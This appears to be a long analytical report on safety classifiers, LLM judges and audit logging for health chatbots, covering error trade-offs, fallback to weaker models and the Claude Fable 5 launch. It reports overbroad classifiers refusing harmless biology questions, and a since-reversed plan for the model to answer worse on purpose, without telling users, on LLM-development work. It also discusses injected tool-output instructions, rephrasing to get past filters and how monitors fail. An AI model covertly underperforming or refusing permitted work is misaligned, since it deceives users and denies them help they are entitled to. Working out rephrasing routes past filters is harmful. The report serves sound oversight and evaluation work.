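The stricter rule would still have caught all three of September's failures, but the judge had flagged one of them only three times, so a rule requiring all four flags would have missed it. Nobody read the December conversations with one or two flags, so a new kind of failure there would have gone unnoticed. An operator who is short of reviewers faces the same choice between false alarms and misses as one who blocks outputs.

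Reviewing flagged conversations by hand takes a long time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a comparison in which physicians took about ten minutes to assess a summary of a patient's records and an LLM judge took 22 seconds. If a flagged conversation also took a person ten minutes, the 595 flags in the earlier worked example would take about 99 hours. At a false-positive rate of 0.38% instead of 0.05%, the review would take about 650 hours.

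Tired reviewers also make mistakes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel reviewed 1,469 real consultations in which clinicians in African primary care had asked an LLM for advice. The organisers divided the cases into batches of 30 and gave each reviewer at most six batches. A second reviewer, who could not see the first one's scores, assessed a random 10% of the cases.

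An LLM judge can reduce the reading, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out by how much when the aim is to estimate an average, such as the mean quality of a chatbot's answers. The judge rates all $N$ answers, people rate a random $n$ of them, and the differences between the two sets of ratings serve to correct the judge's average. Let $n^*$ be the number of human ratings the operator would need without a judge, and $\rho^2$ the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Rearranging Kim's formula gives

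$$n \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Suppose the operator would need $n^*=200$ human ratings without a judge, and the judge predicts 70% of the variation in human ratings ($\rho^2=0.7$). If the judge rates 2,000 answers, people need to rate only 65. More judge ratings barely help, because the number of human ratings can't fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. A judge that predicts none of the variation doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

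Because people rate a random selection, the method can correct for a judge that is consistently too generous. Many developers instead compare a judge with experts once, find that they agree well enough, and then rely on the judge alone. Kim objects that agreement can vary widely within a single task. In one study of empathic communication, agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the aspect they rated, where 1 is perfect agreement.

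Reviewers should therefore read more where the judge is weak. Kim's example has two kinds of item, with 500 of each. The judge predicts 80% of the variation in the first kind and 30% in the second. The plan that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both kinds equally would take about 101, so the reduction is modest.

Kim's method will not find rare failures, though. If 1% of conversations involve a risk of suicide or self-harm, a random sample of 65 will most likely contain one such case or none. An operator who wants to find individual failures needs people to read both the conversations the judge flags and a random sample of the rest, as in the Ash audit. The random sample gives an estimate of how much the judge misses.

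### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one LLM for many tasks, and auditing each one separately would leave its reviewers little time for any of them. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose organising audits around capabilities instead, which are general skills that several tasks share, such as summarising, extracting facts from notes, translating or clinical reasoning.

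They imagine a hospital that uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely in any one of them to reveal a pattern. The hospital pools the reports and finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

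Kellogg and colleagues list what a hospital should measure for each capability, and which measures depend on people.

| What to measure | Measures that need human labels | Measures software can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Experts count factual errors in a sample | LLM judge, tests of medical knowledge |
| Reasoning | Expert review | LLM judge, tests of medical reasoning |
| Style | Expert review | Readability scores, LLM judge |
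| Excessive agreement and refusals | Expert review | LLM judge, standard tests |
| Stability when inputs change | Expert review | Text statistics, LLM judge |
| Toxic or stigmatising language | Expert review | LLM judge, standard tests |
| Fairness between groups | None listed | Comparison of the other measures by group |
| Users' preferences | None listed | How often users accept or edit the output |
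| Cost and speed | None listed | Tokens, time and money per request |

Software can measure cost, speed and how often users edit the output without anyone deciding whether an answer was medically right. Accuracy and reasoning are harder to measure automatically. An LLM judge can score them, but Kellogg and colleagues want people to check the judge regularly, because it is another model that can be wrong. Measuring fairness is less automatic than the table suggests, since comparing error rates between groups of patients requires knowing which answers were errors.

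Asking an LLM the same question several times is an easy way to check some of its capabilities. At a hospital system in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged repeated answers from an LLM that read patient records to report on the quality of sepsis care. The answers agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a patient had refused treatment, which the records state directly, and 88.4% of the time on whether the notes described severe sepsis, which takes interpretation. Reviewers can start with the questions where agreement is low. High agreement does not prove that the answers are correct, because an LLM can give the same wrong answer every time.

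To keep the work manageable, Kellogg and colleagues recommend that software screen outputs continually and people review the ones it flags. Several studies suggest that LLM judges are good enough to do this screening. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports close agreement with physicians' ratings of an assistant that answers patients' questions about operations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of several LLMs could match experts at checking facts in clinical summaries.

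Other evidence is less encouraging. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that judges that performed well in one rating format did not always perform well in another, and that they favoured text written by LLMs. The paper supports using judges to select cases for clinicians but not to work unsupervised. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 studies with human involvement had a median of only three human validators. It proposes a formal review whenever people overrule more than about 15% of a judge's verdicts. That would catch a judge that raises too many false alarms, but people who see only flagged cases cannot overrule a miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) treats misses as especially important because they let unsafe answers escape human review.

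Kellogg and colleagues accept that some uses are too risky for pooled monitoring. An LLM that recommends treatment without a clinician checking it, for example, would still need its own oversight. They also acknowledge that smaller institutions may not be able to afford the computing and staff, and suggest that those institutions monitor only summaries and basic safety, using simple sampling and manual review. Their framework is still a proposal, illustrated with invented cases. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after introducing it, found few direct studies of live monitoring. Those studies were mostly from wealthy countries and disproportionately about radiology.

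### What an audit has to store

An audit requires keeping a record of the conversation, whereas a runtime check can discard the conversation after reaching a verdict. In healthcare, that record may contain some of the most private things a person writes.

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model. Its nine fields cover the time and technical details, the model's version, the user, the patient, the input, the model's intermediate work, the output, the patient's outcome and any user feedback. The version matters because an operator may have replaced the model by the time a reviewer finds a bad answer. The patient's outcome is often the hardest field to fill because it may appear weeks later in another system.

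Leaving out such details makes the record less intrusive but also less useful. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examined how staff at Duke University's health system adopted and used Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's records. The study did not reassess Scout's performance or look at what happened to patients. Logs can record heavy use of a tool even when its answers are wrong.

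The records also accumulate quickly. In about eight months, a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York generated 2.9 million MedLog records on 791,319 patients. Noori and colleagues say such logs need the same protection as other health records, including compliance with American and European privacy law, limits on who can open them and a log of who has done so. They suggest storing a reference to the patient's record instead of copying the text, which leaves fewer copies to leak. A reviewer must still be able to open the original.

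Hospitals can also keep fewer records, or delete the detailed ones sooner and keep summaries. This protects privacy and saves money, but it weakens the audit. An operator that stores a random tenth of its conversations keeps only about ten of every 100 harmful ones. It could instead store the conversations that a check flags as risky, but then it would lose the harmful ones the check missed, which auditors most need to find.

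Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals involve patients, lawyers and ethics bodies in deciding what to disclose about monitoring and when to ask for consent. In the Ash study, asking for consent respected users' wishes but left out everyone who had not agreed. The researchers also worked with records that did not let them identify anyone. This protected users' privacy, but a clinician who found someone in danger could not use the record to contact them. An operator that wants its reviewers to follow up must keep a link to the person's identity, which makes any leak more harmful.

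## The case for responses between blocking and logging

An operator that suspects harm can add a warning, leave out a dangerous detail, delay the answer for a closer check or pass the question to a less capable model, instead of withholding the answer or only logging it. The argument for these responses is that some false positives are unavoidable, so the operator should make each one less disruptive. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of the questions that Fable's classifiers flagged. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, but argued that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

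Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful, $h$ the harm a response prevents if it is, and $c$ the cost to the user if it isn't. On average, the response does more good than harm if

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

Suppose blocking a harmful exchange prevents 100 units of harm, and blocking a legitimate one causes 10. A block is then worthwhile if the exchange has more than a 9% chance of being harmful. A banner with a crisis line might prevent only 20 units but cause 0.2, which makes it worthwhile above about 1%. In the earlier worked example with a false-positive rate of 0.38%, 2.4% of flags were correct, so with these invented figures a banner would be justified and a block would not. A milder response has a lower threshold than a block only if it reduces the harm to legitimate users by a larger factor than it reduces the harm prevented.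 If it halves both, the threshold is the same.

Making false positives less harmful can also tempt an operator to accept more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because this causes trouble for legitimate users, OpenAI lets them retry on a weaker model. If milder responses led the operator in the worked example to accept 3,800 false positives instead of 500, legitimate users would be better off overall only if each false positive did less than about 13% as much harm as before.

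### Warnings and partial answers

The mildest response is to add a warning to the answer without changing it, as the Ash app does with its crisis banner. A false positive is then little more than an unwelcome interruption for the user. But a warning cannot make a dangerous answer safe, so it suits people who may need help better than people who may be planning to hurt others.

A partial answer omits the dangerous detail and gives the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to do this. The training rewards helpful answers, including ones that redirect the user to something safer, and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. The paper compares GPT-5, trained this way, with o3, an older model. On questions with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer and much more helpful, and its remaining safety failures were less severe.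 The two models differ in other ways, but controlled experiments also favoured the new training.

With this method, the model assesses whether its answer is safe instead of inferring what the user intends, which helps when intent is unclear. It could tell both the parent and the person planning an overdose, whose messages each scored 0.6, to ring a poison centre immediately, without giving a figure for a dangerous dose. This would serve the parent fairly well, but a pharmacist with a patient waiting would still need the figure.

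OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) sets out a similar policy for sensitive biology questions. The models give the public high-level information that helps experts, but withhold the detail a novice would need to cause harm. This works if the legitimate users are experts who can supply the missing steps. In healthcare, the detail may matter most to novices, such as a carer measuring out morphine at home who cannot fill in a missing dose from experience.

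*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, where the model still refuses but explains why and offers a constructive alternative. In both approaches the LLM itself decides what to withhold, so a needlessly vague answer is a mild over-refusal that the user may not notice.

### OpenAI's additional checks

If a second check clears a legitimate request, the false positive only delays the user. OpenAI uses a second check for Sol and for Terra, a cheaper model in the same family. Classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes, much like Anthropic's probe. If they detect possible harm in a high-risk area, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then resumes or blocks it.

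OpenAI explained these checks in a help article around the launch of GPT-5.6. A check can be triggered by the content of a request or answer, or by a high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky. In the second case, the checks may apply to every request the account sends to Sol or Terra. A toxicologist who asks many questions about nerve agents might also wait longer for help tidying up a letter. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could also slow down the same person's requests in ChatGPT.

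The account-wide checks are temporary, but new requests that look risky can extend them, so users cannot know when they will end. A later, shorter version of OpenAI's article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* does not mention account-wide checks. It is unclear whether OpenAI has dropped the checks or only stopped describing them.

While a check runs, the user sees a message saying the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. They can wait or, if the app offers it, retry on Luna, a faster and less capable model without these checks. If the answer fails the check, they see "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says such a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation of its rules. For allowed requests, it suggests asking a narrower question and leaving out unneeded procedural details.

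Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can give the response a thumbs-down, where that button is available, but this does not immediately remove account-wide checks. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request, the user can write to its support team. The complaint should include the exact message, the model and product, the time, any request ID, and a brief description without sensitive information. Writing to support may work for a researcher who has lost an afternoon, but it is far too slow for the parent. A patient may also find it hard to describe a medical request without sensitive information.

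### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic switches models automatically. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities, a few tasks in building advanced LLMs, and much of the biology that has both beneficial and harmful uses, including virology, toxicology and drug design.

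When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. Biology and chemistry questions now go to Opus 5, which is newer than the model Anthropic used at launch. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation, though editing the message often helps. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a patient who uploads a long toxicology report could trigger a fallback with a harmless question about it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

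Other companies that build Claude into their software through Anthropic's application programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, their software receives only a notice that the model has stopped. A false positive can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any answer appears, including biology requests. It does this to deter coordinated attacks.

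The larger drawback of a fallback is that the second model's answer may be worse. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, gives some idea of the difference. Sol scored 60.5 and Luna 55.7 after an adjustment for answer length. GPT-5.5, from the previous generation, scored 51.8. For a typical health question, Luna's answer is probably only slightly worse than Sol's. But these scores are averages for the whole test, and the gap may be wider on the specialised questions that classifiers tend to flag.

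Falling back to a weaker model protects against weapons research only if that model is much worse at it, so a vaccine researcher who needs the same capabilities loses access to them too. When a broad classifier mistakenly flags a question about a blood test, the user loses much less.

Anthropic made its classifier very broad at launch. It sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model, Opus, although it triggered in less than 5% of sessions across all subjects. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company knew this safety margin would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier to let through more everyday questions about symptoms and test results. Clinicians should also get more help from Fable, but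 toxicology and virology requests that Anthropic considers dual-use still go to Opus.

### Blocked users and organisations

Suspending an account withholds every later answer instead of just one. OpenAI justifies acting against accounts by arguing that building a biological weapon would probably take repeated help with many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would hinder it. Before suspending an account, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests or remove its access to advanced biology and cybersecurity abilities. It may also notify the police in egregious cases involving biology. The company admits that acting against accounts is "a coarse tool", because legitimate work can look the same as misuse.

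The developer of a health app built on OpenAI's models can send a "safety identifier" with each request, a stable code for the individual patient using the app. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. They let OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole app. It may begin by holding back that user's streamed answers until they pass an additional check.

Further penalties depend on the subject. OpenAI currently applies its general API rules to risky biology and chemistry requests, and its *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a separate process for cybersecurity requests.

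| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for cutting off a user | A policy violation in which OpenAI has high confidence | Suspicious activity above a set level |
| What the user loses | All access under that identifier | Access to the affected models, temporarily, after warnings and human review |
| What the organisation can lose | Access to GPT-5, if high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days | Access for everyone, temporarily, if it sends no identifiers |
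| How to regain access | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier | Support can review a mistake before the seven-day period ends |

The biology and chemistry rules are hard to defend for healthcare. Even high-confidence classifications are sometimes wrong, and a user whose identifier is blocked cannot regain access under it. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a patient blocked by mistake could lose access for as long as they use the app. If several nurses share a login, one nurse's questions could lock out the others.

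### Access for verified professionals

A toxicologist and a would-be poisoner may type the same question. Verifying who is asking gives the operator extra information of the kind Ray showed can reduce errors.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards, including Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply, and Anthropic gives access to organisations it has vetted. By default, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so researchers in effect accept more auditing in return for fewer blocks.

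OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to describe themselves and what they plan to do. Approved users can get help with some sensitive laboratory work, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. OpenAI also offers eligible institutions GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised biology model. The biology programme is for organisations, whereas security researchers can verify their identity as individuals.

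These biology schemes leave out patients and carers. The parent has no research institution to vouch for them and no time to apply. A family doctor treating a poisoning may not qualify either, because the work is clinical care rather than life-science research. Independent researchers have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an earlier scheme, was for selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, even though the company acknowledged its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers.

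People outside these schemes depend on the ordinary classifier being accurate. Anthropic's August update probably did more for them than any verification programme could.

### When a mild response misleads

A mild response, such as a weakened answer, can do more damage than a block if the user does not know that the operator has intervened. The user may rely on the weakened answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. The parent, for example, could take a vague reply about paracetamol to mean that there is little danger.

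This objection became a public dispute when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described an additional safeguard: if Fable detected work on developing advanced LLMs, it would deliberately answer less effectively, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. For biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, users could see that the system had switched models.

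Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, suggested it would weaken the help available to people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

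Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives, and that this had let it release the model sooner. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on LLM development altogether.

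Anthropic's reasons for secrecy deserve some weight. After the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But users cannot report an intervention they don't know about, so hiding a safeguard makes its false positives harder to find and makes it difficult for outsiders to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few.

In healthcare, the case for a visible fallback is much stronger. A nurse who knows that a weaker model answered a question about a dose can check the answer with a pharmacist, but would have no particular reason to do so if the fallback were silent. A visible fallback gives an attacker a clue about what the classifier detects, but for most health questions that risk is small compared with the benefit of warning everyone else.

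Anthropic's own products show when a fallback has occurred, but a health app's developer can set one up through the API without showing users which model answered. Even a label such as "Opus 5" would mean little to most patients. It would be more useful to tell them plainly that a less capable model wrote the answer and to give them the number of a poison centre or nurse line.

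## How often blocking stops legitimate requests

A check that stops any useful share of harm will also stop some legitimate requests. The number depends on how many misses the operator accepts, what information the check has, and how well it uses that information.

### The lowest rate a check can reach

Suppose a health service regularly receives messages about overdoses, and its check can only sort them into three kinds. The figures in this example are invented.

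| Kind of message | Share of harmful messages | Share of legitimate messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fatal dose and gives no reason | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Asks what dose is dangerous because a child may have taken tablets | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Asks for the usual dose | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks the kinds with the highest ratios first. Blocking only requests for a fatal dose misses 40% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. Blocking the questions about children as well reduces misses to 10% but raises wrongful blocks to 20%. Blocking requests for a fatal dose and a random half of the questions about children gives 25% misses and 11% wrongful blocks. Any other rule with 25% misses would have to let through some messages with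 a high ratio and block some with a lower one, so it would block more than 11% of legitimate messages.

These pairs of error rates lie on a curve that Ray calls the false-block and miss frontier. If $I$ is the information available to the check and $\beta$ the highest acceptable miss rate, the lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks is

$$B_I^\star(\beta) = \min\ \Pr(\text{block} \mid \text{legitimate}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{allow} \mid \text{harmful}) \le \beta,$$

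where the minimum covers every rule that uses only $I$.

A check with more information can wrongly block fewer legitimate messages at the same miss rate. Suppose the check could also read the earlier conversation, and that most parents had already mentioned the child's age or symptoms. Suppose also that questions about children make up 5% of harmful messages and 15% of legitimate ones when the conversation includes such details, and 25% and 3% when it doesn't. The check can now allow the questions with details, so it misses 15% of harmful messages and blocks 5% of legitimate ones. Without the conversation, the same miss rate would have meant blocking 17% of legitimate messages. An operator willing to miss 40% of harmful messages would gain nothing, because the best rule at that miss rate is still to block only requests for a fatal dose.

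A check also has to be able to use the information. Ray paired each of 123 tool calls with an identical call, changing only whether the instruction behind it came from the user or from text that the agent had read in a tool's output. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance at identifying the unauthorised one. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 97% of pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%, and a half-billion-parameter model remained at chance.

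Guardrails usually reduce a message to a single score, which discards much of the information in the text. Moving the threshold only trades blocked legitimate requests against missed harmful ones, and the best trade-off possible with that score may be much worse than the best possible with the full text. Better training can close this gap, but it cannot supply information missing from the text, such as whether the person asking is a nurse.

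Current models can block a large share of legitimate requests when they are set to miss few attacks. Ray had 23 LLM judges score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attackers' goals. When Ray set the threshold for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, to keep misses below 10%, it missed 1% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything, largely because the sample was small. The standard version of the calibration method needs at least 19 harmful examples to guarantee a 5% miss rate, and Ray calibrated on half of the 35 at a time, which is fewer than 19.

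### When blocked users rephrase or leave

The frontier applies to a fixed stream of requests, but people who are blocked may give up or rephrase. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one legitimate question and the check blocks 100 of them. If all 100 give up, the rate of wrongful blocks is 10% and 100 people have no answer. If all 100 rephrase and 80 get through, the service receives 1,100 legitimate requests in total and blocks 120. The rate is then higher, at 10.9%, but only 20 people have no answer.

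Rephrasing also helps people with harmful aims. If a check misses a share $\beta$ of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of $H$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

If a filter misses 5% of harmful attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance to 5%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.5% per attempt, which means wrongly blocking more legitimate requests. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume attempts are independent, whereas a rephrased message resembles the original.

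Logs from before the check was active, however many there are, cannot be used to determine how much intervention an agent will need afterwards. In Ray's proof, two agents behave identically and get the same scores from a judge until a gate blocks a harmful action. One agent then stops, while the other proposes a new harmful action that the gate must also block. The second agent needs more intervention to keep it safe, but its earlier logs are no different from the first agent's.

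The break-even rule for milder responses therefore needs another term. With $p$ the probability of harm, $h$ the harm a block prevents and $c$ its cost to a legitimate user, Ray's rule is in effect to block if

$$p\,h - (1-p)\,c \ge \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the extra cost to expect later if the check blocks now instead of allowing. With the earlier figures of 100 for $h$ and 10 for $c$, a block was worthwhile above a 9% chance of harm. If blocks also drive patients away from the service, at a later cost of 20, the chance of harm must exceed 27%. If a block usually makes an attacker give up, $\Gamma$ is negative and the operator should block more readily.

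A gate also performs better when it can use its past observations and actions. In a two-step model of retries that Ray solved exactly, a gate with a fixed threshold had an average cost of 1.14 when it kept the risk at 5%. A gate that used its full history kept the risk at the same level with a cost of 0.55.

Ray also ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a gate. A strict gate cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.7% to 0.4%. However, it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, and completion fell only to 24.3%, but it reduced attack success only to 3.2%, a drop that could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running. Ray attributes such cases to the gate changing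 what the agent did next.

### Refusal rates in live services

Anthropic reports that its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. It reports that the 2026 version flagged 0.05% of traffic.

The 2025 figure is the difference between Claude with classifiers and Claude without them, so it excludes requests the model would have refused anyway. The increase was not significant, so the true effect could have been zero or noticeably larger than 0.38 points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2026 figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, during a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Users therefore had no blocks to respond to by rephrasing or leaving, and by Ray's argument the rate could change once the classifiers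 start blocking.

Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so neither figure is a false-positive rate. Someone would have to read the flagged requests to find out what share were legitimate. At most 0.05% of all traffic in the December test was both legitimate and flagged.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's effect. For comparison, the developers rebuilt the older design with separate input and output classifiers. This version refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower. Two of the intermediate designs had even lower rates, at 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the first two-stage system. Most of the apparent improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps different training, thresholds or traffic.

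An operator can largely choose its refusal rate by setting the classifier's threshold. In most of the tests, the developers set the classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how many attacks got through. Readers can tell little about a classifier's quality from a low refusal rate unless they also know the share of attacks it missed at the same threshold.

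The rate within a subject can also be much higher than the rate for all traffic. If 0.05% of requests are flagged, and all of them are specialised biology and chemistry questions that make up 1% of traffic, the rate among such questions is 5%, or 50% if they make up only 0.1% of traffic. Neither of Anthropic's figures is broken down by subject, so a toxicologist cannot tell from them how often to expect a block.

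### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the clearest case of an operator choosing to accept many wrongful blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much larger safety margin than in any of the company's earlier launches, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. In its June launch post, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

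The company had two reasons for the wide margin. First, legitimate and dangerous biology can look alike. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, and that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Second, the margin leaves room for error. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it.

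*Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, says the team should pay particular attention to false positives because they would restrict what the service could do. The team considered it acceptable for the guardrails to miss some bad outputs in a closed pilot. That policy is sensible for a small trial of a chatbot about government services, though it would be reckless for weapons research.

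Anthropic put fallbacks at fewer than 5% of sessions, but complaints began within hours of the launch. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terms were enough to trigger the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider triggered fallbacks with questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier fired almost as soon as a new session began in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

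Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Complaints resumed when the model returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots from users whose questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and unsolved problems in cancer research had set off the safeguards. The notice they saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

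Screenshots show that harmless questions could trigger the classifier, but they can't show how often this happened, because few people post screenshots of ordinary answers. The same question may also get different results for different users. Some observers suspected that the system was also evaluating users' earlier conversations, which is plausible because the classifiers take stored memories as input.

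The complaints and the company's figure can both be accurate. If 4% of sessions included a biology question and all of those sessions triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%. The company's figure is also a share of sessions, not requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the 2026 classifiers. If each session contained 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, a 5% rate per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request.

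A count of fallbacks can understate their effect on users. If the second of 20 questions triggers the classifier and the user does not switch back, Opus writes 19 of the answers.

### A test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, gives a rough idea of the rates by subject. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions, taking the first 15 in each of eight subjects and asking for only the letter of the answer. The page gives the prompt wording and software version, so others could repeat the procedure. However, it names the raw result files without linking to them, and a new run cannot confirm the original numbers because the classifier has since changed.

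| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable blocked 43 of the questions (36%), and Opus 4.8 answered all 43. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals. The result is believable because Anthropic says it launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked.

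The 36% means little by itself because it depends on how many of the eight subjects involve biology or chemistry. The rates for single subjects are more useful, but each is based on only 15 questions, so even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. The page emphasizes that Fable blocked school biology more often than virology, but a difference of 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

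In this test, a block appeared as an error message. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in other evaluations Claude Code passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log. Evaluators who didn't check that log would have credited Fable with answers that Opus wrote.

### The August update

The July relaunch included a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic added after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the old one. The new classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

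Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger a fallback with Opus 5. Someone with a question about prions could therefore choose Opus 5 from the start, but they would not get Fable's greater ability.

Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier in August. In its own testing, the classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks, where Fable sends a request to a weaker model, by about 85% across Anthropic's products.

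Anthropic did not publish how many fallbacks occurred before and after the change, or what share were mistakes. Most importantly, it gave no miss rate. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not say how much more harmful content now gets through.

The missing figure matters because such a reduction can come from a more accurate classifier or from one that simply blocks less. The company says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would reduce wrongful blocks without extra misses. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the classifier allows more requests. In the invented overdose example, an operator could cut wrongful blocks by 90%, from 20% to 2%, just by no longer blocking questions about children, but misses would rise from 10% to 40%.

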